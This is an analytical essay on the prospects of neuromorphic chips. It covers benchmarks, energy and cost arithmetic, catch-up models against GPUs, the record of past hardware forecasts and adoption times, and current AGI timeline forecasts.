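NeuroBench, a benchmark suite designed by a large group of neuromorphic researchers, tries to standardise such comparisons. Its algorithm track, which doesn't require a neuromorphic chip, measures a model's accuracy, memory footprint, sparsity of connections and activity, and number of operations. Its system track measures speed and energy on real hardware. The first tasks included recognising keywords, detecting objects with event cameras and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals. NeuroBench is useful for testing whether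 a spiking method works, but a chip could get the best scores on it without being any closer to running a large language model.

Rager and Webster's table gives the energy per floating-point operation (FLOP, a single multiplication or addition) as 10<sup>−12</sup> joules for an A100 GPU, 10<sup>−13</sup> for the human brain and 10<sup>−14</sup> for a nanowire network. On these figures, the nanowires look 100 times as efficient as the GPU.

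To compare spiking networks with ordinary ones, Rager and Webster needed to convert synaptic operations into FLOPs. They took operation counts from López-Randulfe and colleagues, who had classified handwritten digits with both kinds of network, and calculated a rate of about 10 FLOPs per synaptic operation. They warn that the rate could vary on other tasks, which is likely because the spiking network used less than one spike per neuron, close to the best case. If another task needed as many synaptic operations as FLOPs, the rate would be 1, and any figure based on the rate of 10 would become ten times worse.

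Rager and Webster use the exchange rate in their formula for the brain, but they calculate their nanowire figure differently, by dividing the energy of a single 10-millisecond pulse by the number of junctions. This counts one useful operation for every junction, whether or not it contributed to an answer, and leaves out the electronics that would feed signals in and read results out. They say they expect a more comparable figure once someone has measured repeated pulses.

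The 10-millisecond pulse also limits speed. A network with the 160 million junctions listed in the paper's table, taking one pulse after another, would do about 16 billion operations a second, counting one per junction per pulse. An A100 can do about 312 trillion, so matching it would take nearly 20,000 such networks. The table also lists a maximum signal rate of a billion per second, which would more than close that gap. But the energy figure doesn't come from a test at that speed, so the 100-fold advantage is best treated as a reason to do the experiment.

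### From operations to finished work

What people want from an AI system is a correct answer or a completed job. If a chip uses *e* joules per token, an attempt takes *n* tokens and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, then

energy per finished task = *e* × *n* ÷ *p*

assuming that somebody can check which attempts succeeded. A chip can do well on *e* and still lose if the model it can run is long-winded or often wrong. With SpikingBrain2.0's first score on the mathematics competition, 33% against the conventional model's 77%, and attempts of equal length, a spiking chip would have to use 2.3 times less energy per token just to match the conventional model's energy per correct answer. The later round of training cuts that handicap to about 1.6.

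The number of tokens matters more as AI systems take on longer jobs. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Each step also adds to the text the model has to take into account at the next one. Agents therefore need a lot of memory and fast prompt reading, and Loihi 2 read prompts more slowly than the H100.

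Several organisations now test whole systems on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of measured power while meeting speed targets. The InferenceMax benchmark estimates total cost per million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis notes in *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* that tests like these measure how well hardware serves agents, and that a separate test is needed to measure whether the agents complete their tasks correctly. Both tests are essential for chips that can run only certain models, because a system that serves twice as many agents per megawatt gains nothing if its model succeeds half as often.

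*MLPerf Power* (2024) describes an energy-efficiency benchmark for systems ranging from microwatts to megawatts, so one method could in principle cover both a sensor chip and a data centre. The comparisons would still serve different purposes, because energy use can decide whether a battery-powered sensor is possible at all, while a data centre can usually buy more electricity.

### What an energy saving is worth

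Suppose electricity makes up a share *s* of the cost of running an AI service, and a new chip does the same work with *k* times less energy while every other cost stays the same. The total cost falls to

1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

times what it was. With *s* = 0.15 and *k* = 100, this comes to about 0.85, a saving of 15%. Making the chip a thousand times more efficient again would add almost nothing, because the saving can never exceed *s*.

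In practice *s* is probably lower. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment, full of Nvidia's GB200 systems and running at 71% of capacity. Cooling and other losses add 14% to its energy use, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying these out gives about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing roughly $590 million. The total annual cost is $8.5 billion, so *s* is about 7%, and a chip that used 100 times less energy would cut the total by about that much.

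The share depends on the assumptions, though not enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven, which puts *s* between about 4.5 and 8.5%. More expensive electricity raises *s*. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, that electricity costs about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using that figure in Epoch AI's model gives an *s* of about 14%.

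The electricity for a single chatbot reply costs very little. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. At Epoch AI's price, the electricity for a million such replies costs about $50.

The formula favors the new chip because it assumes that all other costs stay the same. If those costs change by a factor *c* for the same amount of work, the total becomes *c*(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. With *s* at 7% and *k* at 100, the new chip loses its advantage once *c* passes about 1.075, so **a neuromorphic system that used a hundredth of the energy but cost 8% more to buy and house would be more expensive overall**. For a young product with low sales and immature software, the extra cost could easily be far more than 8%.

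Efficient chips would also need less cooling, smaller substations and perhaps smaller buildings, so the share of costs they could reduce is larger than the electricity bill alone. Bernstein puts cooling at about 4% of capital costs, but most of the money goes on servers.

The calculation is different for an operator that can get as many chips as it wants but no more electricity. (Whether power is that scarce is a separate question.) The chip could then raise output per megawatt by up to *k* times, and the operator might pay a high price for it. To get the full gain, however, everything else in the building would also have to become *k* times more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that for each watt a GPU draws at peak, its server draws 1.53 watts in total. Networking and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. The building therefore draws 2.44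 watts for each watt that goes to a GPU, so GPUs account for about 41% of its power.

If a new chip did the GPU's work with a hundredth of the power and nothing else changed, output per megawatt would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.59 + 0.0041), or about 1.7. If cooling and electrical losses also shrank in proportion to the equipment they serve, the gain would be about 2.3. To approach a gain of 100, designers would have to eliminate most of the processors, network links and storage around the chip, or make them far more efficient. In-memory designs might achieve some of this, since they are designed to move less data, but a bench test of a single chip can't show how much.

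### A moving target

Conventional accelerators keep delivering more computation per dollar. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip, the H100, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the 2016 chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Across many chips, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 32% a year.

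Estimates for energy efficiency are similar. Epoch AI gives an improvement of 40% a year for leading chips, although it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29%. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years, or rose by 26% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by 34% a year in the leading machines, almost entirely because operators adopted better chips.

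Whole systems can improve much faster than this on particular jobs. Koparkar, writing for Nvidia, reports that the company's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous GB300 NVL72 on coding agents, at as little as 1/35 of the cost per token. These are Nvidia's own best-case measurements. Arithmetic circuits don't become 30 times more efficient in one generation, so much of the gain presumably comes from memory, networking and software, and from workloads that the older system handled badly.

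Nvidia (2026) reported in November that Vera Rubin also led the agent tests in MLPerf Endpoints, a new industry benchmark. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. Other companies are moving at a similar pace. Google released its seventh-generation TPU in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping its Trainium3 chip a month later.

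Better software can also make older chips faster. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the software company doubleAI reports that its optimisation system tripled a DeepSeek model's peak throughput on Nvidia's B200, compared with vLLM, a standard program for running language models. The result also beat published results for comparable GB300 systems. A neuromorphic prototype with twice the throughput of the original B200 setup would have fallen behind the same chip after this software change.

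Counting arithmetic operations misses gains of this kind. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Agent work per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold. If the energy efficiency of each operation also improved by 40%, useful work per watt would have risen about 2.5-fold. This is a rough calculation from a single year, and the pace may not last.

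Better algorithms are another source of progress. The price of running a model of a given ability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that algorithms become about three to four times more efficient each year. Neuromorphic chips can benefit from these gains if they can run the new algorithms. But most algorithms are developed on GPUs, so the best new ones may suit little other hardware.

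Physical limits could slow the efficiency gains of conventional chips. Katti and colleagues put the energy floor for ordinary CMOS circuits at around 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation, and see the long trend towards more efficient computing flattening as chips approach it. The H100's 1.4 TOPS/W in 16-bit arithmetic works out to about 710 femtojoules per operation, roughly seven times the floor. If efficiency kept rising by 40% a year from 2022, the best chips would reach the floor in about 2028.

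However, 100 femtojoules is hard to treat as an absolute barrier. Loihi 2 is itself a CMOS chip, and its headline figure works out to 67 femtojoules, helped by the connections it skips. The minimum energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers and on what counts as an operation. Reducing precision has been one of the main ways to save energy, but common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

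A slowdown in CMOS would also help some neuromorphic chips much more than others. Digital spiking chips use the same transistors as GPUs and would run into the same limit, but analog and memristive devices might get past it. Makers of conventional accelerators can still cut the energy their chips use to move data, for example by putting simple processors inside or next to the memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes this approach as the most promising near-term remedy and predicts that it will complement GPUs. Conventional chipmakers could therefore adopt much of what makes neuromorphic hardware attractive while keeping their own software.

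### How long would catching up take?

Suppose the best conventional accelerator is now *g* times better than a neuromorphic chip on some agreed measure, such as finished tasks per megawatt. The neuromorphic chip improves by a factor *a* each year and its rival by a factor *b*. Buyers won't switch for a tie, so the newcomer has to be *m* times better. It gets there after *T* years, when

*a*<sup>*T*</sup> = *g* × *m* × *b*<sup>*T*</sup>

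Dividing both sides by *b*<sup>*T*</sup> and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln(*g* × *m*) ÷ ln(*a*/*b*)

With a 30-fold gap and a required margin of 3, a neuromorphic chip that doubles its performance every year against a rival improving by 40% needs about 12.6 years. If it quadruples every year, it needs about 4.3. All these inputs are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to the growth rates:

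| Yearly improvement of neuromorphic chip | Rival improves 1.26× | Rival improves 1.4× | Rival improves 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 26 years | 65 years | never |
| 2× | 9.7 years | 12.6 years | never |
| 4× | 3.9 years | 4.3 years | 9.6 years |

The first two columns use the low and high ends of the efficiency trends for conventional chips, and the third uses the rough figure for agent work. Growth rates matter far more than the starting gap. Halving the gap from 30 to 15 shortens the 12.6 years by only about two years, while cutting the neuromorphic chip's yearly improvement from 2× to 1.5× adds more than 50 years.

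A 30-fold gap is plausible. In the test of reading long prompts, the H100 used about a quarter of the energy estimated for Loihi 2. If the best GPUs have since improved by 26 to 40% a year, the gap is now 10- to 16-fold, even for a very small model that Loihi can run. No neuromorphic system exists for a model with a trillion weights, so the formula can't be applied at that size.

Sustained yearly doubling is a demanding assumption too. Intel's research page still lists Loihi 2, from 2021, as its newest neuromorphic chip. By that standard, *a* has been 1 for five years, and the formula gives no catch-up date. But hardware improves in jumps, and one good design can bring as much improvement as many years of steady growth. If a new chip cut the 30-fold gap to 3-fold, the wait at 2× against 1.4× would drop from 12.6 years to about six. A 90-fold jump would make neuromorphic hardware competitive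 at once, provided the gain held up in a complete system running a useful model.

Neuromorphic production would also have to catch up. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures quantity rather than efficiency, so it doesn't belong in the calculation above, but the same formula works for market share. A neuromorphic company that supplied one ten-thousandth of the computing power sold today would have to grow 2.5-fold every year just to keep that share. If it grew fivefold every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach 1%.

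## How have earlier forecasts of new computing hardware turned out?

The catch-up formula needs growth rates that nobody knows in advance, so most forecasters have named a date instead. The best-known date for neuromorphic hardware was 2025, predicted by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. The Wall Street Journal reported the prediction in March 2020, when Intel announced Pohoiki Springs, a research machine with 768 of its first Loihi chips. According to the passage quoted in ETCentric's *Intel to Unveil Experimental Neuromorphic Computing System* (2020), Gartner expected neuromorphic chips to be the "predominant computing architecture" for new, advanced uses of AI by 2025. RedShark News' *Intel is building a brain the size of a planet* adds that Gartner expected the chips to displace GPUs.

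The forecast that neuromorphic computing would replace GPUs did not come true. Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The highest figure in a recent estimate of neuromorphic chip sales for 2025 is $340 million, or about 0.3% of that. By October 2025, Gartner (2025) was listing neuromorphic computing alongside GPUs as a component of "AI supercomputing platforms".

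Gartner had also expected conventional computing to nearly stop improving in 2025. In the catch-up formula, this puts *b*, the rival's yearly improvement factor, close to 1. Almost any progress in neuromorphic chips then looks like enough to catch up. Intel was more careful. Converge Digest's *Intel readies Pohoiki Springs neuromorphic research chip* (2020), which covered the same announcement, describes neuromorphic systems as "not intended to replace conventional computing systems".

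### What the field expected in 2017

Researchers in the field made more modest predictions, but some of those were also too early. In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* reported that optimists at a workshop at IBM's research centre in California thought commercial products for server farms could appear in as few as two years. *Emerging tech* (Smolaks, 2025), a briefing for data-centre operators, dates the first off-the-shelf neuromorphic processor to 2022, when BrainChip began taking orders for Akida boards that plug into an ordinary computer. Three years later, deployments were still mostly in research, academic and government organisations.

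Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project at Manchester, gave the only forecast in the article with a probability attached. Asked when neuromorphic technology would produce low-power components that could be used in mobile phones, Furber said five years, with 80% confidence. It is surprisingly hard to say whether this came true. Akida was on sale by 2022 and runs on milliwatts, so a component that *could* go into a phone arguably existed. If the question was whether phone makers would adopt such parts, the answer looks like no. (Even a clear miss wouldn't prove much, since one in five predictions made with 80% confidence ought to fail.)

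Furber's 2017 description of the state of neuromorphic hardware has held up better than the forecast. Furber saw "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application" in which the hardware beat the alternative, and Smolaks used nearly the same words in 2025.

The article's title suggested that neuromorphic chips could either become efficient hardware for deep learning or be forgotten. IBM's later work fits the first outcome quite well, since NorthPole dropped the spikes that TrueNorth had used. Dharmendra Modha, IBM's chief scientist for brain-inspired computing, said the team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the design's mathematical potential, in remarks reproduced in *PNAS* (Modha, 2025). Chips that kept their spikes were mostly used in sensors, a small market that the title didn't mention.

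So part of the field moved towards what was commercially useful by making its chips less like the brain. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether a chip like NorthPole counts as neuromorphic, because that could determine whether a forecast about "neuromorphic hardware" comes true.

### SyNAPSE and the memristor

DARPA, the US defence research agency, set out in 2008 to build electronics that could scale to the size of a biological brain, through a programme called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). The first awards went to HRL Laboratories, Hewlett-Packard and IBM. History of Information's *The SyNAPSE Neuromorphic Machine Technology Project Begins* describes an initial phase devoted to nanometre-scale artificial synapses of adjustable strength. IBM's long-term goal under the programme was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses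 that would draw one kilowatt and fit into two litres.

The programme's main product was TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with a million neurons and 256 million synapses that drew about 70 milliwatts. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reported that it used a hundredth of the power of the best existing chips on complex processing, but had orders of magnitude fewer synapses than the brain.

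The shortfall was larger for synapses than for neurons. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have the 10 billion neurons and draw about 700 watts, within the power budget. But 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips, drawing about 27 kilowatts before counting the links between them. Intel's Hala Point, built a decade later, has 128 billion synapses, so reaching 100 trillion would take about 780 of these machines.

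IBM also left out the features that had made the programme unusual. TrueNorth used ordinary transistors instead of the new synaptic components, and it couldn't learn on the chip, although the programme's name included "adaptive" and "plastic". IBM probably had a working chip in 2014 only because it gave up on the difficult materials problem.

In 2008, HP researchers announced that they had made a memristor, and in 2010 the company partnered with the memory maker Hynix, aiming for products in 2013. HP missed that date, and in 2014 it announced The Machine, a new kind of computer with memristors at its center. A year later it said the first version would use conventional memory, and it never brought a memristor product to market.

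Forecasts of neuron counts have done better. Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons to be available by 2026. SpiNNcloud announced in 2025 that Leipzig University would use its new SpiNNext chip to simulate 10.5 billion neurons, so the forecast was at least realistic. It helped that one of the paper's authors works at SpiNNcloud, because builders know what they have planned and can increase the neuron count by adding chips if they have enough money. The forecasts that have gone wrong were about whether customers would find the systems useful, which builders don't control.

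### Market forecasts

The same paper, published in *Nature* in January 2025, quoted a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach US$556.6 million by 2026. The forecast is hard to check because nobody seems to know the market's size precisely. Jon Peddie Research, which studies the chip market, estimates 2025 sales at between $87 million and $340 million, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Neuromorphic AI Processor Report Explores Brain-Inspired Chips* (2026). The firm expects growth of 50 to 52% a year, which implies sales of roughly $130 million to $520 million in 2026. By these estimates, the forecast was somewhere between slightly too high and more than four times too high.

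The firm's own forecast is for sales of $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion by 2031 to 2034. This looks like the 2025 range with compound growth applied. Sales of $87 million growing 50% a year would reach $3.3 billion in 2034, and sales of $340 million growing 51% a year would reach $4.1 billion in 2031. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether annual growth of 50% continues for six to nine years.

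The firm's unit forecast doesn't obviously support the $4.1 billion figure. The firm expects shipments of more than 100 million chips by 2031, at an average price of $9 to $12. At those prices, 100 million chips would bring in $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, and reaching $4.1 billion would take at least 340 million chips, even at $12 each. "More than 100 million" could include 340 million, but it would be an odd way to describe a number that large.

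We could infer little about AGI even if the highest figure proved right. Epoch AI estimates that a single gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, and the entire neuromorphic chip market of the early 2030s would come to less than half of that. The forecasting firm expects most of the revenue to come from connected gadgets and other small devices, and says the chips won't replace GPUs.

### How long other hardware took

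The main problem with past neuromorphic forecasts is that their dates were too early. Looking at other hardware that started in a laboratory and had to be adopted by chip factories or data centres can help us estimate a realistic date.

| Technology | Early milestone | Volume use | Years | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 1970, 256-bit array | 2012, in phones | 42 | material |
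| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 1986, first images | about 2019 | 33 | light source, mirrors, whole machine |
| Magnetic memory (MRAM) | 1995, room-temperature junctions | 2006 as a niche product, about 2019 in large foundries | 11 or 24 | materials |
| FinFET transistors | 1998, Berkeley device | 2011 | 13 | transistor shape |
| 3D XPoint memory | 2009, stacked test chip | 2017 | 8 | material and layout |
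| GPUs for deep learning | 2009, Stanford experiments | mid-2010s | about 6 | software |
| Google's first TPU | 2013, project begins | 2015 | 2 | chip design |

EUV lithography prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. A FinFET is a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin, so the gate can wrap around three sides. MRAM stores bits as directions of magnetisation.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting date chosen. In 1989, Hitachi researchers built a transistor much like the FinFET. If counted from then, the FinFET took 22 years. The TPU does its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of simple units that pass numbers to their neighbours, which computer scientists described in 1978. If counted from then, the TPU, the fastest case in the table, took 37 years. Neuromorphic hardware is likewise nearly 40 years old if counted from Carver Mead's chips, 18 if counted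 from HP's memristor, and nine if counted from the first Loihi.

The table also covers only technologies that reached the market, so it omits HP's memristor and the superconducting computer that IBM worked on until 1983. Leaving out such cases makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

A list of past forecasts assembled from memory can also leave out successes, and this opposite bias is harder to notice. People write about famous failures, whereas a new material that arrives on schedule soon becomes an ordinary part of a chip. In 2013, the year HP missed its target, Panasonic began mass-producing microcontrollers with resistive memory, which stores data in much the same way as a memristor, but few people outside the industry noticed. Similarly, chipmakers had made the insulating layer in transistors so thin that making it any thinner looked impossible. Hafnium oxide solved the problem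 because a layer about three nanometres thick could do the job of one nanometre of the old material. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) recounts that the Belgian institute imec had it working by 2007.

New hardware can also fail after reaching volume production. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a type of memory they said was up to a thousand times faster than flash. It went on sale in 2017 and worked, but flash stayed far cheaper, and too few customers needed a memory between flash and DRAM in speed and price. Micron left the business in 2021. Intel followed in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

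### Why some hardware is fast

The slow cases needed new materials or new factory machines, while the fast ones used production lines that already worked. Chris Auth, who leads process development at Intel, explains the difficulty in *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (Patel, 2026). Intel's next manufacturing process, 14A, has about 2,000 steps, and engineers have to tune each one until it gives the same result on thousands of wafers a week. They have worked on 14A for more than three years and are still settling the details, even though it follows a process that Intel already runs.

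A few unfamiliar manufacturing steps can sharply reduce the share of chips that work. If each of 2,000 steps goes right 99.99% of the time, about 82% of chips work. If a new material adds ten steps that go right only 95% of the time, that share drops to about 49%. (The percentages are invented, and real defects aren't independent.) Engineers can fix the ten steps, but each attempt means running more wafers through the production line and waiting for the results.

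Suppliers also have to be persuaded. McLellan reports a talk by Paolo Gargini, who long chaired the industry's technology roadmap. Gargini's rule of thumb was ten years of academic and laboratory research, then about five for manufacturers and equipment makers to bring the technology to market. Extra money doesn't shorten this timeline by much. Because toolmakers, chipmakers and materials companies depend on one another, the industry can usually support only one of the competing options, so a promising material can lose simply because the industry chose another.

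This rule has produced at least one good forecast, which required little judgement about the merits of each new technology. At a conference course about a year and a half before McLellan wrote, academics proposed several new kinds of transistor for the 5-nanometre generation of chips. Industry experts replied that FinFETs and copper wiring had each taken ten years to get from academic success to high-volume manufacturing, so none of the new ideas could be ready before about 2025. They expected 5-nanometre chips to use copper wires and something very like the existing FinFETs, and the chips that went into volume production in 2020 did.

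The same reasoning gives a rough date for analog in-memory chips. IBM described its 64-core HERMES chip in 2023. If that counts as the academic success, adding ten years gives about 2033. The chips could arrive sooner, because manufacturers already know how to make phase-change memory. But that experience covers only part of the problem, because a digital memory cell only has to distinguish a few states, while an analog cell has to hold a fairly exact value for months or years. The chips could also never arrive, if no company decides to build them.

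Digital spiking chips are different, and the fast cases in the table can mislead forecasts about them. Google took about 15 months to get its first TPU from the start of design into its data centres, using a manufacturing process that was no longer the newest. A company could build a new spiking chip about as quickly, but that has been true since at least TrueNorth in 2014, and spiking chips still haven't spread. Google knew what it wanted the TPU for, because it was worried about the cost of running speech recognition for its users. Video games paid for the development of GPUs long before anyone trained a large network on them. The table shows how long it takes to deliver a chip with a known use, which spiking chips have lacked.

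New chips with conventional designs also fail. Intel bought the AI chip company Nervana in 2016 and dropped its chips in 2020 in favour of chips from another company it had acquired. Nervana's chips were digital accelerators for ordinary deep learning and did not use exotic materials or spikes.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave one explanation for why unusual chips have so few useful workloads. Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks lost out for decades. Their main training method was known by the 1980s, but the computers of the time were too slow to show what it could do. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in video frames. The following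 year, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

The lock-in then builds in steps. Researchers try ideas that run quickly on GPUs because they can run more experiments, so most of the ideas that succeed suit GPUs. Nvidia designs its next chip around those ideas. The H100, for example, has circuits specifically for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Everything else then looks slower by comparison, and spiking networks, which were already slow to train on GPUs, fall further behind.

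IEEE Spectrum's article shows that neuromorphic computing was already far behind deep learning in adoption in 2017. The main neuromorphic conference drew a few hundred people, while deep-learning meetings drew many thousands. TrueNorth had about 130 users at some 40 institutions, while almost every web company and computer science department was using deep learning on conventional chips, with mature tools and plenty of trained engineers.

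Hooker's argument is a reason not to treat the dominance of GPUs as proof that brain-like computing is inferior, but it isn't evidence that brain-like computing is better, because an approach can have few users whether it was bad or just unlucky. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told IEEE Spectrum that TrueNorth's energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account, because the demonstrations had used an early and less accurate form of deep learning. Dally had an obvious interest in saying so, but the weak scores of the language model on Loihi 2 suggest that accuracy is still a problem.

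The hardware lottery affects a forecast mainly through *m*, the margin by which a newcomer must win before buyers switch. GPUs overcame the lock-in of ordinary processors, but in the 2009 Stanford experiments they were up to 70 times faster at a job researchers already wanted to do, and anyone could buy them in a shop. If the gap is 30 and neuromorphic chips double yearly while a rival improves by 40% a year, raising *m* from 3 to 10 adds more than three years to the wait.

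### What builders expect now

*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reported in early December that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, plans to devote 10 to 15 years to a new and "possibly neuromorphic" architecture modelled on the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. That period would end between 2036 and 2041. Tan has reasons to talk about what comes after GPUs, since Nvidia dominates that market, but if he only wanted attention he would presumably have picked an earlier date. The range also matches Gargini's rule.

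Tan was describing an ambition, and the word "possibly" means Intel might build something else. A month earlier, *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reported that Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, had included neuromorphic and in-memory computing in the company's technology roadmap, along with quantum computing, chips that communicate by light, new materials and AI accelerators.

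Some analysts now give similar dates. Smolaks puts wide deployment between 2030 and 2040. In *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI*, Jon Peddie Research expects neither neuromorphic nor light-based chips to displace Nvidia before 2028 "at the earliest", which rules out very little. These dates are cautious compared with Gartner's 2020 prediction, but the later ones can't be checked yet.

Start-ups are a less reliable guide, because large orders and famous backers don't guarantee that a company will produce chips. OpenAI committed to buying $51 million of hardware from Rain AI, a neuromorphic company in which Sam Altman had invested. Rain AI then failed to raise the $150 million it needed, Smolaks reports, and the hardware never appeared. Investors have since backed Unconventional AI at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Money on this scale could speed up a design, but Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired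 AI Chips*, which covers a talk in which Nervana co-founder Naveen Rao made the company's case for brain-inspired chips, gives no delivery date.

Pessimistic claims can also become outdated. In October 2025 Smolaks wrote that IBM had no plans to sell its NorthPole system. By August 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reported that IBM had moved the chip toward production. Smolaks also wrote that all neuromorphic chips were still for prototyping and demonstration, with commercial uses years or decades away. That is hard to reconcile with Jon Peddie Research's estimate that 3 to 8 million shipped that year.

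None of these people gives a probability that neuromorphic hardware will be the leading hardware when AGI arrives. A machine-summarised wiki gives a figure of 1 to 3% but no derivation, so we can't tell whether it reflects evidence about chips, a guess about AGI timelines, or just intuition. The figure also leaves out the chance that neuromorphic hardware matters a good deal without leading, for instance by running a tenth of the world's AI.

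## How soon is AGI expected, and does it need brain-like efficiency?

Current forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the 2050s. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also define AGI differently. Some mean AI that can take over a company's AI research, while others mean AI that can do nearly every office job at a reasonable price.

### What the forecasts say

In February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts on Metaculus, which pools volunteers' predictions, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The site's four-part definition of AGI fits the question here rather badly. It requires general robotic abilities, which office work doesn't need, and an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In May, Goodheart Labs combined Metaculus with two other platforms and got a median of 2031,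 with an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and 2043.

Expert surveys give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

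The "if" makes the dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a mathematical model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expected this in mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speedup.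 The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19) ≈ 21 months

and points to spring 2028.

An earlier version of the model relied on the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised that version for depending too heavily on one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether task length grows faster than exponentially. Changing this parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The project has since added two other methods, based on coding speed and company revenue, and all three give similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same few people chose the inputs for each method.

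The project's forecasts moved again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so a large change in the forecast depends on one imprecise estimate for one company.

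Several well-known individuals also expect AGI soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. Patel argues that AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because a company can test a new training method by measuring the results, without a theory of why it works. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

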